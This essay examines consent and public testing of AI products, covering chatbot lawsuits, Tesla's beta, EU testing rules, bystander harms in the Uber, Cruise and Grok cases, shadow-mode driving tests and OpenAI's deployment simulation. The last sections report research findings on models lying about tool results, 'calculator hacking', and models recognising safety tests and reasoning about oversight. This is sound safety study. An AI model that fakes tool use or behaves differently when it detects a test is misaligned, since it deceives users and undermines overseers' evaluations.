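The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, alleges in a federal suit that OpenAI failed to warn users that its chatbot could encourage delusions and paranoia.

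No court has made a finding on any of these claims. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, ordered the state cases to proceed together. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases and reports that Murphy paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13, including some about other mental health harms. Daily Journal also reports that the Soelberg estate's federal suit is going ahead separately. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

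Tech Justice Law, describing another of the coordinated cases, accuses OpenAI of a strategy of "releasing powerful AI products to the public and learning from what happens". OpenAI might accept most of that description, since it has defended iterative deployment in similar terms. The dispute is about the testing OpenAI did before release and whether the people it learned from could have known it was doing so.

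### What payment does

Payment is some evidence of willingness. Someone who spends $10,000 on driving software, or $100 a month on a chatbot subscription, very likely wants it and has probably read something about it. But they may still misunderstand the product, and may be willing to pay a high price partly because they overestimate what it can do.

People also tend to use a thing more once they have paid for it. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer randomly assigned 60 people buying theatre season tickets to pay full price or receive a discount. Over the first half of the season, those who had paid full price used about four of their five tickets, and those with a discount used just over three. The plays were the same, so the difference came from the money already spent. The effect faded in the second half of the season. If drivers behave similarly, a large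 payment might keep them using a beta after a few frightening moments that would have put off someone who got it free. Nobody seems to have tested this with driving software, though the free trial of 2024 would have been a good opportunity.

People in medicine have argued for years about trials that patients pay to join. Usually researchers pay the volunteers, and review boards worry that too much money will tempt volunteers to ignore the risks. Defenders of patient-funded trials say that some treatments, especially for rare diseases, would otherwise never be tested, and that adults may spend their savings as they like. Critics reply that patients who have paid don't want to be in a control group, so the trials tend to be poorly designed, and that a clinic can use the word "trial" to sell a treatment that doesn't work.

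Ambrosia, a California company, is an example of what the critics have in mind. From 2016 it charged people $8,000 to join a trial of blood plasma infusions from young donors. Every participant got the plasma, so there was no control group. The Food and Drug Administration warned the public against such infusions in 2019, and the company halted its treatments.

In the journal *Cell Stem Cell* in 2015, Danielle Wenner, Jonathan Kimmelman and Alex John London argued that patient-funded trials escape the checks that normally make research rigorous and fair. They wanted independent experts to review each trial's merit before it could go ahead, but did not call for a ban. In the United States, a company that wants to charge for an experimental drug in a trial needs the FDA's permission, has to show that it could not run the trial without charging, and may recover only its direct costs.

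Unlike most of these patients, Tesla's customers were not desperate. They were also buying a car feature that often worked, whereas Ambrosia's customers had little reason to expect any benefit. But the beta, like Ambrosia's trial, had no proper comparison group, and customers who had paid for the software would probably have objected to being put in one. Tesla could also charge as much as customers were willing to pay.

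Patients in clinical trials often believe that every decision about their treatment is made for their own benefit, when some decisions serve the study. Ethicists call this the therapeutic misconception. Paying customers seem at least as likely to make the same mistake, because a seller is supposed to be serving them.

### The European Union's consent rule

The EU's AI Act includes a consent requirement for people in some AI tests. Articles 60 and 61 cover tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop and test a system under an authority's supervision. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, deciding who gets public benefits and marking exams.

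Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires a company to get people's freely given consent before they take part in a test. The company must clearly explain the test's purpose, how it will run and how long they will be in it. It must tell them that they may refuse or leave at any time, without giving a reason and without being disadvantaged. It must also explain how they can ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded, and give them a dated copy of what they agreed to.

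This is far more than Tesla or OpenAI gives a customer, but the list does not mention the risk of injury. The company has to describe the "possible inconvenience" of taking part. That wording may be adequate for software that ranks job applications, but it would poorly describe the dangers of a car.

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* makes an exception for police, who may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test does not harm the people involved and the police delete their data afterwards. The Act also has a general exemption for research and testing before a product goes on the market, but it does not cover tests in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026)).

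In July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus package amended the Act. It postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for the testing rules. The amended rules took effect that day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026). Companies therefore have to obtain consent for these tests well before they have to meet most of the standards the tests are meant to check.

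The amendments also extended Article 60, which originally applied to a list of sensitive uses, to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. Vehicles and aircraft come under a new provision, the EU AI Act's *Article 60a* (2026). Each member state can decide whether to allow tests of these, and if it does, it must set up a framework that includes the consent requirement. The framework need not require the system's decisions to be reversible, which is sensible because a vehicle's movements on the road cannot be undone.

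Even so, the new rules would probably do little for paying customers. They apply to temporary tests of systems not yet on the market, and Tesla sells its software in Europe as an approved driver-assistance product. A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. A company has to explain the test and let each person refuse if it tries out recruitment software on 200 job applicants, but not if it gives a new model to millions of subscribers, however much it expects to learn from them.

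## What is owed to bystanders who never agreed

Even fully informed consent covers only the person who gives it. An owner who switches on unfinished driving software can accept the risk that it will injure them, but they cannot accept that risk for a pedestrian crossing the road ahead.

Pedestrians already face some danger from ordinary traffic, and nobody asks their permission when a new car model goes on sale. A company can reasonably argue that pedestrians have no special complaint unless its self-driving tests make the street more dangerous than usual. But somebody has to check whether they do, and nobody had done so properly before the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car.

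### Elaine Herzberg

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, spent 20 months on the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
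|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead, and classed her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have had her in view |
| 1.2 | The software determined that a collision was imminent and held off braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |
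| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software kept reclassifying Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle, as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber would not have learned much about that hazard from more field data. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators sometimes met people crossing there between junctions, and it trained them to deal with jaywalkers. Uber knew that its cars shared the road with such people, and it relied on the operator to protect them.

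The one-second delay was supposed to prevent sudden braking for false alarms and give the operator time to take over. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the crash entirely, not just reduce its severity. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking partly to avoid radar interference. After Herzberg's death, Uber changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's system on.

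The operator was streaming a television show. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They named her inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor supervision. Five months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had no safety division.

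The NTSB also listed Herzberg's behaviour as a contributing factor. She was crossing at night, away from a crosswalk, and had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. That might matter to a court deciding on damages, but it doesn't mean she had agreed to take part in a test. A company that tests cars in a city has to expect some pedestrians to be drunk, distracted or very young.

### Cruise in San Francisco

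On 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco. A hit-and-run driver had first struck her as she crossed against a red light, knocking her into the robotaxi's path. According to prosecutors, the robotaxi stopped, failed to detect her underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet (Local News Matters, 2024). She survived life-threatening injuries and later reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with General Motors, according to ArcaMax.

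Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, but a human driver who had just felt the car run over someone would very likely have stayed where they were.

Cruise had to send NHTSA a written report within a day. Its description of the crash ended when the car first stopped, leaving out the dragging that followed. According to the consent order between Cruise and NHTSA, Cruise had given the agency a video of the whole event earlier that day, so it had not hidden the dragging completely. But its ten-day report also left out the dragging, and Cruise did not describe it in a report until the following month, according to Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise maintained that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith.

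California's DMV said that the video Cruise showed its staff ended at the first stop, and that the agency learned about the dragging from a different one. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play the full video to officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had relied on it to show the dragging rather than mentioning it themselves.

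Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reports that the DMV took away Cruise's licence to run driverless cars and that the company suspended driverless operations nationwide. Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty. In November 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, under what Claims Journal (2024) describes as a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

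These were small sums for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing the licence did far more damage. The omission mattered to bystanders because they could not inspect the robotaxis or switch them off themselves. They relied on regulators to do that, and the regulators needed Cruise to tell them what had happened.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The first two cases involved companies' own test fleets, but in the third a customer was driving. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt. Tesla still labelled Autopilot's steering feature a beta at the time.

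Earlier Autopilot trials concerned people inside the car. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* identifies this case as the first with a third-party victim. That weakens a carmaker's usual defence that the driver knew the risks. Tesla (2025) argued in a court motion that it had given extensive warnings, which the driver, McGee, "neither read nor followed", but Benavides and Angulo had no opportunity to read them.

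The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on unsuitable roads, checked their attention only through the steering wheel, and did not design it to brake for objects outside the lane. Tesla replied that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

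In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla had to pay only its own share of the compensation. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, of which Tesla owed $23.1 million, and Tesla owed Benavides's estate $19.5 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

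Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla and, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, want the court to overturn the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million.

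The verdict may therefore be changed or overturned. Even if it stands, it concerns one crash with a very careless driver and does not establish how often Autopilot made drivers careless.

### Why the supervisor matters to everyone else

In Tempe and Key Largo, the person at the wheel was the bystanders' last protection. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk, 2019) sets out what a company should have to show before relying on such a person. The supervisor has to be alert enough to react in time and has to handle the failure correctly. The software also has to fail in ways a human can catch, because nobody can supervise a car that drives perfectly until half a second before it swerves into a cyclist.

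Koopman and Osyk treat the car and its supervisor as one system. The system's failure rate is the software's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the supervisor does not correct. If the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the supervisor misses one in 1,000 of them, bystanders face one uncorrected mistake per million miles. If engineers improve the software to one mistake every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor gets bored and misses one in 50, bystanders face one uncorrected mistake every 500,000 miles, which is twice the original risk.

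These numbers are invented, but the effect they illustrate is well established. NTSB investigators reviewed research from aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring, and concluded that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, especially when failures are rare.

Studies of drivers support this. In a small field trial by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drivers who had used Volvo's lane-centring system for a month were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as when they started. Even watching the road may not be enough to prevent a crash. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues, most of them at Volvo, reported a test-track study in which 76 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for half an hour and then failed to avoid an obstacle. Twenty-one of them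 hit it while looking straight at it, apparently because they had come to expect the car to deal with it.

Using trained test drivers may not be enough to protect bystanders. Uber's operator was trained, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge of the system as a factor. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it improved its training, but it also put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system immediately alerted operators who looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

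An employer can do all of this, but a carmaker can do only some of it with customers. Tesla's cars now use a cabin camera to check whether drivers are watching the road. But no manager reviews the recording with the driver the next day, and Tesla has a commercial reason not to annoy people who pay for the software. In December 2025 Musk said a new version would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in most US states, and a driver who is texting is less able to protect pedestrians from the software's mistakes.

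Customers have some advantages over test drivers. They are in their own cars, often with their families, and they are going somewhere, whereas Uber's operator was driving round an 11-mile loop for the second time that evening. There seems to be no good direct comparison of the two groups, so I would not assume that a million subscribers protect bystanders as well as a supervised team of test drivers would, and Tesla has not shown that they do.

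### Sexualised images made with Grok

An AI model can harm bystanders, including people whose photographs a stranger has found. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Some of the photographs were of children. Grok often posted the results publicly under the original picture.

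The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images that users created from text alone, so it is not a count of victims.

On 9 January, X let only paying subscribers generate images through Grok's public replies, although free users could still make images in the separate Grok app. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the change turned the creation of unlawful images into a "premium service". Within a week, X announced that it would stop everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok on the platform to put real people in revealing clothing.

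Charging for the feature had some use, because a subscriber has usually given the company a name and a payment card, which may discourage abuse and help the police. But it gave the women in the photographs no say, and it meant that X earned money from the people who could still use the feature.

A driver who supervises a car can protect bystanders from the software's mistakes, but Grok's users were the ones trying to cause harm, so only the company could protect the victims. It could have recognized the danger before a public release, because apps that digitally undress people had been causing scandals for years.

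### Whether lower total risk is enough

Companies often justify exposing bystanders to risk by pointing to the lives a technology will save overall. But a car can reduce total risk and still treat some people unfairly, as the transport researcher Noah Goodall shows in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016). He discusses a patent for an automated car that, when driving between a large truck and a small car, moves away from the truck and closer to the small car to minimise expected harm. Over millions of miles, truck drivers will have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, a transfer of risk "without anyone's consent". Small cars also tend to be cheaper, so the extra crashes may fall mostly on poorer people.

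Driver assistance could likewise make motorists safer while putting pedestrians at greater risk. Tesla came close to describing such a tradeoff in the Benavides case, when it argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while making many other people safer. The emboldened drivers would endanger the people in front of them.

A company can answer this objection by publishing its results for each group separately. Waymo does this, and its figure for pedestrians is a much better reply than a total would be. But Waymo's cars had to drive many millions of miles to produce that figure, and the first pedestrians to encounter them had no such evidence. Goodall thinks the public may accept some transfers of risk if companies disclose and justify them, which leaves open what should happen if the public does not.

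### Asking a community instead of each person

A paramedic testing a new treatment for cardiac arrest cannot ask an unconscious patient for consent. US rules still allow some such trials if a review board approves them and the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish the results afterwards. *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) proposes these rules as a model for testing automated vehicles. It argues that passengers can consent individually but a company cannot ask everyone its cars might meet, so approval by public authorities could serve much of the same purpose.

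The comparison with emergency medical trials has a weakness, because the medical rules apply only to patients who are in life-threatening situations, whose existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and who might benefit directly from the treatment being tested. In Tempe, the test car itself created the danger to pedestrians. Some emergency trials also let people opt out in advance by wearing a bracelet, but pedestrians had no similar way to opt out of Uber's test.

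Public approval can also mean very little. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car, so Uber did not have to explain to the state why one operator was enough. California consulted the community but gave it no power to refuse. In August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission heard hours of public comment. City officials had objected, partly because the cars were getting in the way of firefighters, but the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Less than two months later, Cruise's robotaxi dragged the pedestrian.

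*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the public more power through "consent assemblies". In each assembly, a randomly chosen group that resembles the wider population hears evidence from different sides and decides whether to consent and on what conditions. An assembly in Tempe might well have asked who was checking the camera recordings.

The proposal is speculative, and Kyi and colleagues designed it for decisions about personal data, not physical danger. It would also bind people who disagreed with the assembly, whereas individual consent exists partly so that others cannot volunteer you for something. Eligibility would be hard to decide too, because a city could choose members from its residents, but Grok's victims could be anywhere in the world.

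### Sharing what the tests reveal

Goedicke and colleagues also want companies to share their test data through a trusted body, with extra detail about crashes, near-crashes and moments when a human had to take over. They call this an imperfect proxy for consent. Their argument is partly about fairness, since people near the cars bear the risk while the company keeps most of the knowledge. It is also practical, because if one company learns that its software misreads a person pushing a bicycle, its competitors should not have to hit someone to discover the same problem.

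Sharing the data is probably the most useful substitute for consent, because it could prevent some injuries and would help a regulator or an assembly make a better decision. But it would not give anyone the right to refuse, and it would benefit the public in general rather than the person who was injured. The data also show pedestrians who did not agree to be filmed, so sharing them could create another consent problem. Judging by Cruise's reports, the body receiving the data would also need some way to check them.

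### Liability and insurance

If bystanders can't refuse the risk, a company should at least pay for the harm. The prospect of paying may also make it more careful. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla in the Benavides appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that large verdicts would turn manufacturers into insurers of every injury related to an innovative product and lead them to abandon features that save lives. This is a serious concern if courts judge a 2019 car by later standards, but it is a weaker objection to paying people who had no part in the decision to use the product.

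Compensation is slow and uncertain. Benavides's family and Angulo waited more than six years for a verdict, and the appeal continues. They also had to prove a defect, and Tesla was held liable for only a third of their losses. Many cases never reach a jury. Electrek reports that Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits since the verdict. These settlements may suit the families, but other road users learn little from them about what went wrong.

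Compulsory insurance would help only if the required amounts were realistic. The Benavides jury valued Angulo's losses alone at 14 times the $5 million that California requires test companies to be able to pay. Tesla considered $15 million the most he should get, before any reduction for McGee's share of the blame, and even that is three times the state's figure.

Britain passed a law in 2018 to get compensation to crash victims sooner. If an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer has to compensate the victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. A pedestrian does not have to prove that the software was defective. But the law does not cover driver assistance, so someone hit by a car that its owner was supposed to be supervising would still have to argue about who was to blame.

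## What a system running silently can and cannot show

Insurance only helps people after a crash, but a company can avoid creating the danger at all by testing new software silently, in shadow mode or by deployment simulation. It is hard to justify exposing anyone to a fault that such tests could have found, so it matters how much they can reveal.

### How shadow mode works

Tesla described its shadow mode in a letter to the California DMV, which the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International reported in February 2018. Tesla belonged to the state's programme for testing automated vehicles but had no disengagements to report for 2017, because it had not tested in autonomous mode on California's public roads. It also claimed in the letter to develop its software with data from "billions of miles" of customers' driving. Driving with features in shadow mode did not count in the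 state's reports, because they covered only cars in autonomous mode and these features run "without actuating vehicle controls". Tesla wrote that it could safely compare the features with Autopilot and with the way people drive.

The software uses live sensor input to identify what is around the car and propose an action, such as braking or moving left. Another program compares the software's output with a reference, often the driver's own steering and braking. Rules that engineers wrote in advance, called triggers, then determine whether the car saves and uploads a short clip. Tesla labels what the clip shows, trains its software on it and sends the new version back to the cars to run silently again.

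Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described one such project at a conference in 2021. Tesla wanted cameras alone to judge the distance and speed of other vehicles, so it could stop fitting radar. It ran a new neural network silently in customers' cars and compared its output with the old network, the radar and the driver's behaviour, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021). Engineers had written 221 triggers by hand, Dynamically Typed reports. Some flagged disagreement between the cameras and the radar, and others flagged situations that might need special care, such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on the roof. After seven rounds of this process, the team had a million ten-second videos, about 2,800 hours of driving.

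Silent running works well for testing distance estimates. The distance to a lorry, say 200 feet, is the same whoever is driving, so Tesla can check the software's estimate without letting the software steer.

In the same way, Uber might have found the fault that killed Elaine Herzberg. Its software kept reclassifying her, and a trigger for objects whose label keeps changing could have saved a clip whenever the software did this with someone else pushing a bicycle. An attentive driver would also have braked well before the software planned to, and shadow mode can catch that kind of disagreement. Uber would still have had to write the right triggers and look at the clips.

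### When the software would have done something else

Shadow mode is less useful for working out what would have happened next. Suppose a customer is driving at 30 mph, or 44 feet per second, and a van parked 130 feet ahead signals to pull out. The driver slows steadily to 15 mph over three seconds, and the van moves into the lane. The silent software would have kept the car at 30 mph.

After three seconds the real car has travelled 99 feet. The software's imaginary car has travelled 132 feet, which puts it in the same place as the van. The comparison therefore records a collision, but the van's driver may have pulled out only because the real car slowed down. If the real car had kept its speed, the van's driver might have waited, or might not have looked, and the two would have crashed. The clip doesn't show which would have happened, because it contains only the van's response to a car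 that slowed.

If the two cars' speeds diverge at a steady rate *a*, the gap between them after *t* seconds is ½*at*². Here *a* is about 7.3 feet per second squared, so the gap is under 4 feet after one second, about 15 feet after two and 33 feet after three. The recording is therefore a fairly good guide for the first second but a poor one by the third.

A silent system's mistakes can also look safer than they are. If the software would have braked hard for a shadow on the road, the clip shows that it was wrong, but not whether the driver behind would have stopped in time.

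Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, proposed a more careful form of silent testing, which they called virtual assessment of automation in field operation. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) describes a program that compares the driver's path with the one the software would have taken. If the two differ by more than a set distance, the program checks whether the sensors had misread the scene, estimates how dangerous the software's choice was, and saves the cases that still look serious. Even with perfect sensing, it can report false collisions like the one with the van, and a person has to remove them.

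One difficulty is that sensors record the world from the real car's position. In *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, Wang (2021) therefore converts the positions of surrounding objects to fit the imaginary car, and gives each imaginary car a limited lifetime before replacing it with a new one. Short lifetimes keep the recording useful, but some dangerous decisions take longer to unfold, as Uber's did in Tempe.

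Weber and colleagues suggest replaying recorded traffic only until the software departs from what the original driver did. After that, computer models of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians would react to the software. The imaginary van could then wait or pull out, but the result would depend on how well the model imitates van drivers. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the models' validity is crucial, and in 2021 they knew of no one who had used the Darmstadt method in city traffic.

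Shadow mode also hides small errors that would build up. Suppose the software steers slightly too far to the left. While a person drives, the car stays in the middle of the lane, so the software starts from a good position every time it proposes an action. The difference between its steering and the driver's may be too small at any moment to set off a trigger. If the software were in control, the car would drift towards oncoming traffic, and the software would have to recover from a position in which it had never seen a careful driver.

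A public beta reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When an owner takes over, Tesla learns that the owner was worried, but not whether the software would have handled the situation. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test platform that keeps the software running in parallel after a safety driver takes over, to identify unnecessary interventions. Like a silent system, the platform has to estimate what would have happened on the road if the driver had done nothing.

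### What the triggers miss

A fleet can encounter a strange situation without reporting it if no one has written a trigger to detect it. At the 2021 conference, someone asked Karpathy whether Tesla could automate writing triggers. He thought this would be very hard, because general triggers would not match the ways the network failed. A person has to realise that tunnels might be a problem before the cars can collect examples of them. Dynamically Typed suggested that trigger number 222 could be a moving truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, which few engineers would have listed in advance.

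Comparing the software with the driver can reveal some problems that no engineer thought of, because the driver may react to them. But it works only if the software's fault would have changed how the car moved. Su, who spoke to managers at Chinese carmakers and self-driving companies for the trade site 42HOW, gives the example of software that briefly fails to detect an object while a later stage fills in the gap. The car would have driven as the human did, so the comparison would not reveal the fault, even though the same lapse could matter a great deal at a busier junction.

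The comparison also treats the driver as the standard. If a driver rolls through a stop sign where the software would have stopped, the system may record the software's correct decision as an error. If the driver goes too fast and the software would have done the same, it records nothing. Good drivers also differ from one another, as when one coasts towards a red light and another brakes late.

Someone therefore has to decide whether the driver or the software was right and, if the software was wrong, whether it misjudged the situation or failed to see it properly. Su found that companies still needed people to trace many of these disagreements back through the software by hand. Some had collected shadow data they had not managed to use. Billions of silent miles are little evidence of safety unless the company also discloses how many disagreements it found and how many it examined.

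Even a perfect set of triggers would not show how safe the finished system is. Wachenfeld (2017), one of the inventors of silent testing, presents it in *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* as a way to collect data for a safety assessment. He combines it with a plan that still relies on live use, limiting how much people use automated cars at first and adjusting the limit as real use provides more evidence.

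### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation applies a similar idea to language models, using past conversations instead of live traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in five steps.

1. They choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard everything after it.
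2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. They fix a way of measuring each known kind, using another model as a grader. The share of replies that the grader flags is their forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, they apply the same measurement to its real conversations and see how accurate the forecast was.

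The fifth step is the most useful for judging the method because it lets the company find out when it was wrong. The 1.3 million conversations came from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They were used to track 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search or other tool.

The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave and that the company already used in safety reports. The other used the previous model's rate of misbehavior as the forecast for the new model.

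### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation did best at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. For changes of at least 1.5 times, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism. The real rate changed each time, but the models had produced no failures on those prompts, so OpenAI had nothing to compare.

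These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because they cover only rates that changed a lot, and nobody knows before release which rates those will be. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16. Most of the 27 cases also come from releases that the team studied afterwards. The team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results only for GPT-5.4. It filed a first set before the release in March 2026 and replaced it in April, after improving the simulation but before the team had seen the results.

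For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as those of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.66). Assuming no change worked well because many of the two models' rates were close. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8.

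The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

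In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The real rate was about 21 times the forecast, and a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

To find the cause of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have produced the same rates as the released product. This one did not, and the mismatch explained most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without it, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team thinks the mismatch arose mainly because the simulation generated replies through different software from the live product. The team says it has since fixed this, and the accuracy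 of forecasts for later models will show whether the fix was enough.

The audit for unknown problems did better. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This is encouraging, but it rests on one fairly common fault that the team already knew about when they ran the test. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

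The simulation also does not look like a test, which is an advantage because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than with real users. When a separate copy of GPT-5.2 was asked to judge whether transcripts came from a test, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones. The pattern was similar in GPT-5.2's own written reasoning, which discussed how the model was being overseen in 62% of tests for scheming, or pursuing hidden aims, but in only 0.08% of simulated conversations and 0.12% of real ones.

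### The next message and the next action

The simulation stops after one reply, so it doesn't show what the user would have said next. In early trials, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, and one reply is probably enough to reveal many faults, such as an invented search result.

Emotional dependence can grow over months, as Adam Raine's parents allege it did in his conversations with GPT-4o. In a replay, the new model writes one reply to a conversation that the old model helped to shape. It cannot gradually make a user more dependent, just as driving software that runs silently cannot steer the car out of its lane. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance slightly less often, but the rate rose to about two and a half times its previous level. Technical mismatches may explain that error, but I would not rely on single replies to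 detect this kind of harm.

With agents, the problem arises within a single turn, because one request can lead to hundreds of actions. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions, a model imitated the tools. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

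That is an impressive improvement, but a realistic session can still differ from what would have happened. The original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path, and those sessions may matter most for safety.

### Whose conversations OpenAI used

For the ChatGPT forecasts, OpenAI left out people who had refused permission, temporary chats, its employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, outside developers' traffic and anything with a file attached.

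These exclusions protect privacy but make the sample less representative. People planning fraud are probably more likely than most to use temporary chats or refuse permission, so the forecasts may be less informative about deliberate misuse than about the model's behaviour with ordinary users.

The team also tried conversations from people who had given much more specific permission. The people in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, got free access to ChatGPT and explicitly agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations for each model were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The forecasts still correctly showed which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. Outside researchers could therefore run a rough version of this test with better consent and without OpenAI's private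 records, though the conversations will become less useful as people find new uses for AI.

### What still needs live use

Silent methods keep an untested system from directly affecting road users and chatbot users, but they take away some of those people's privacy and leave important questions unanswered.

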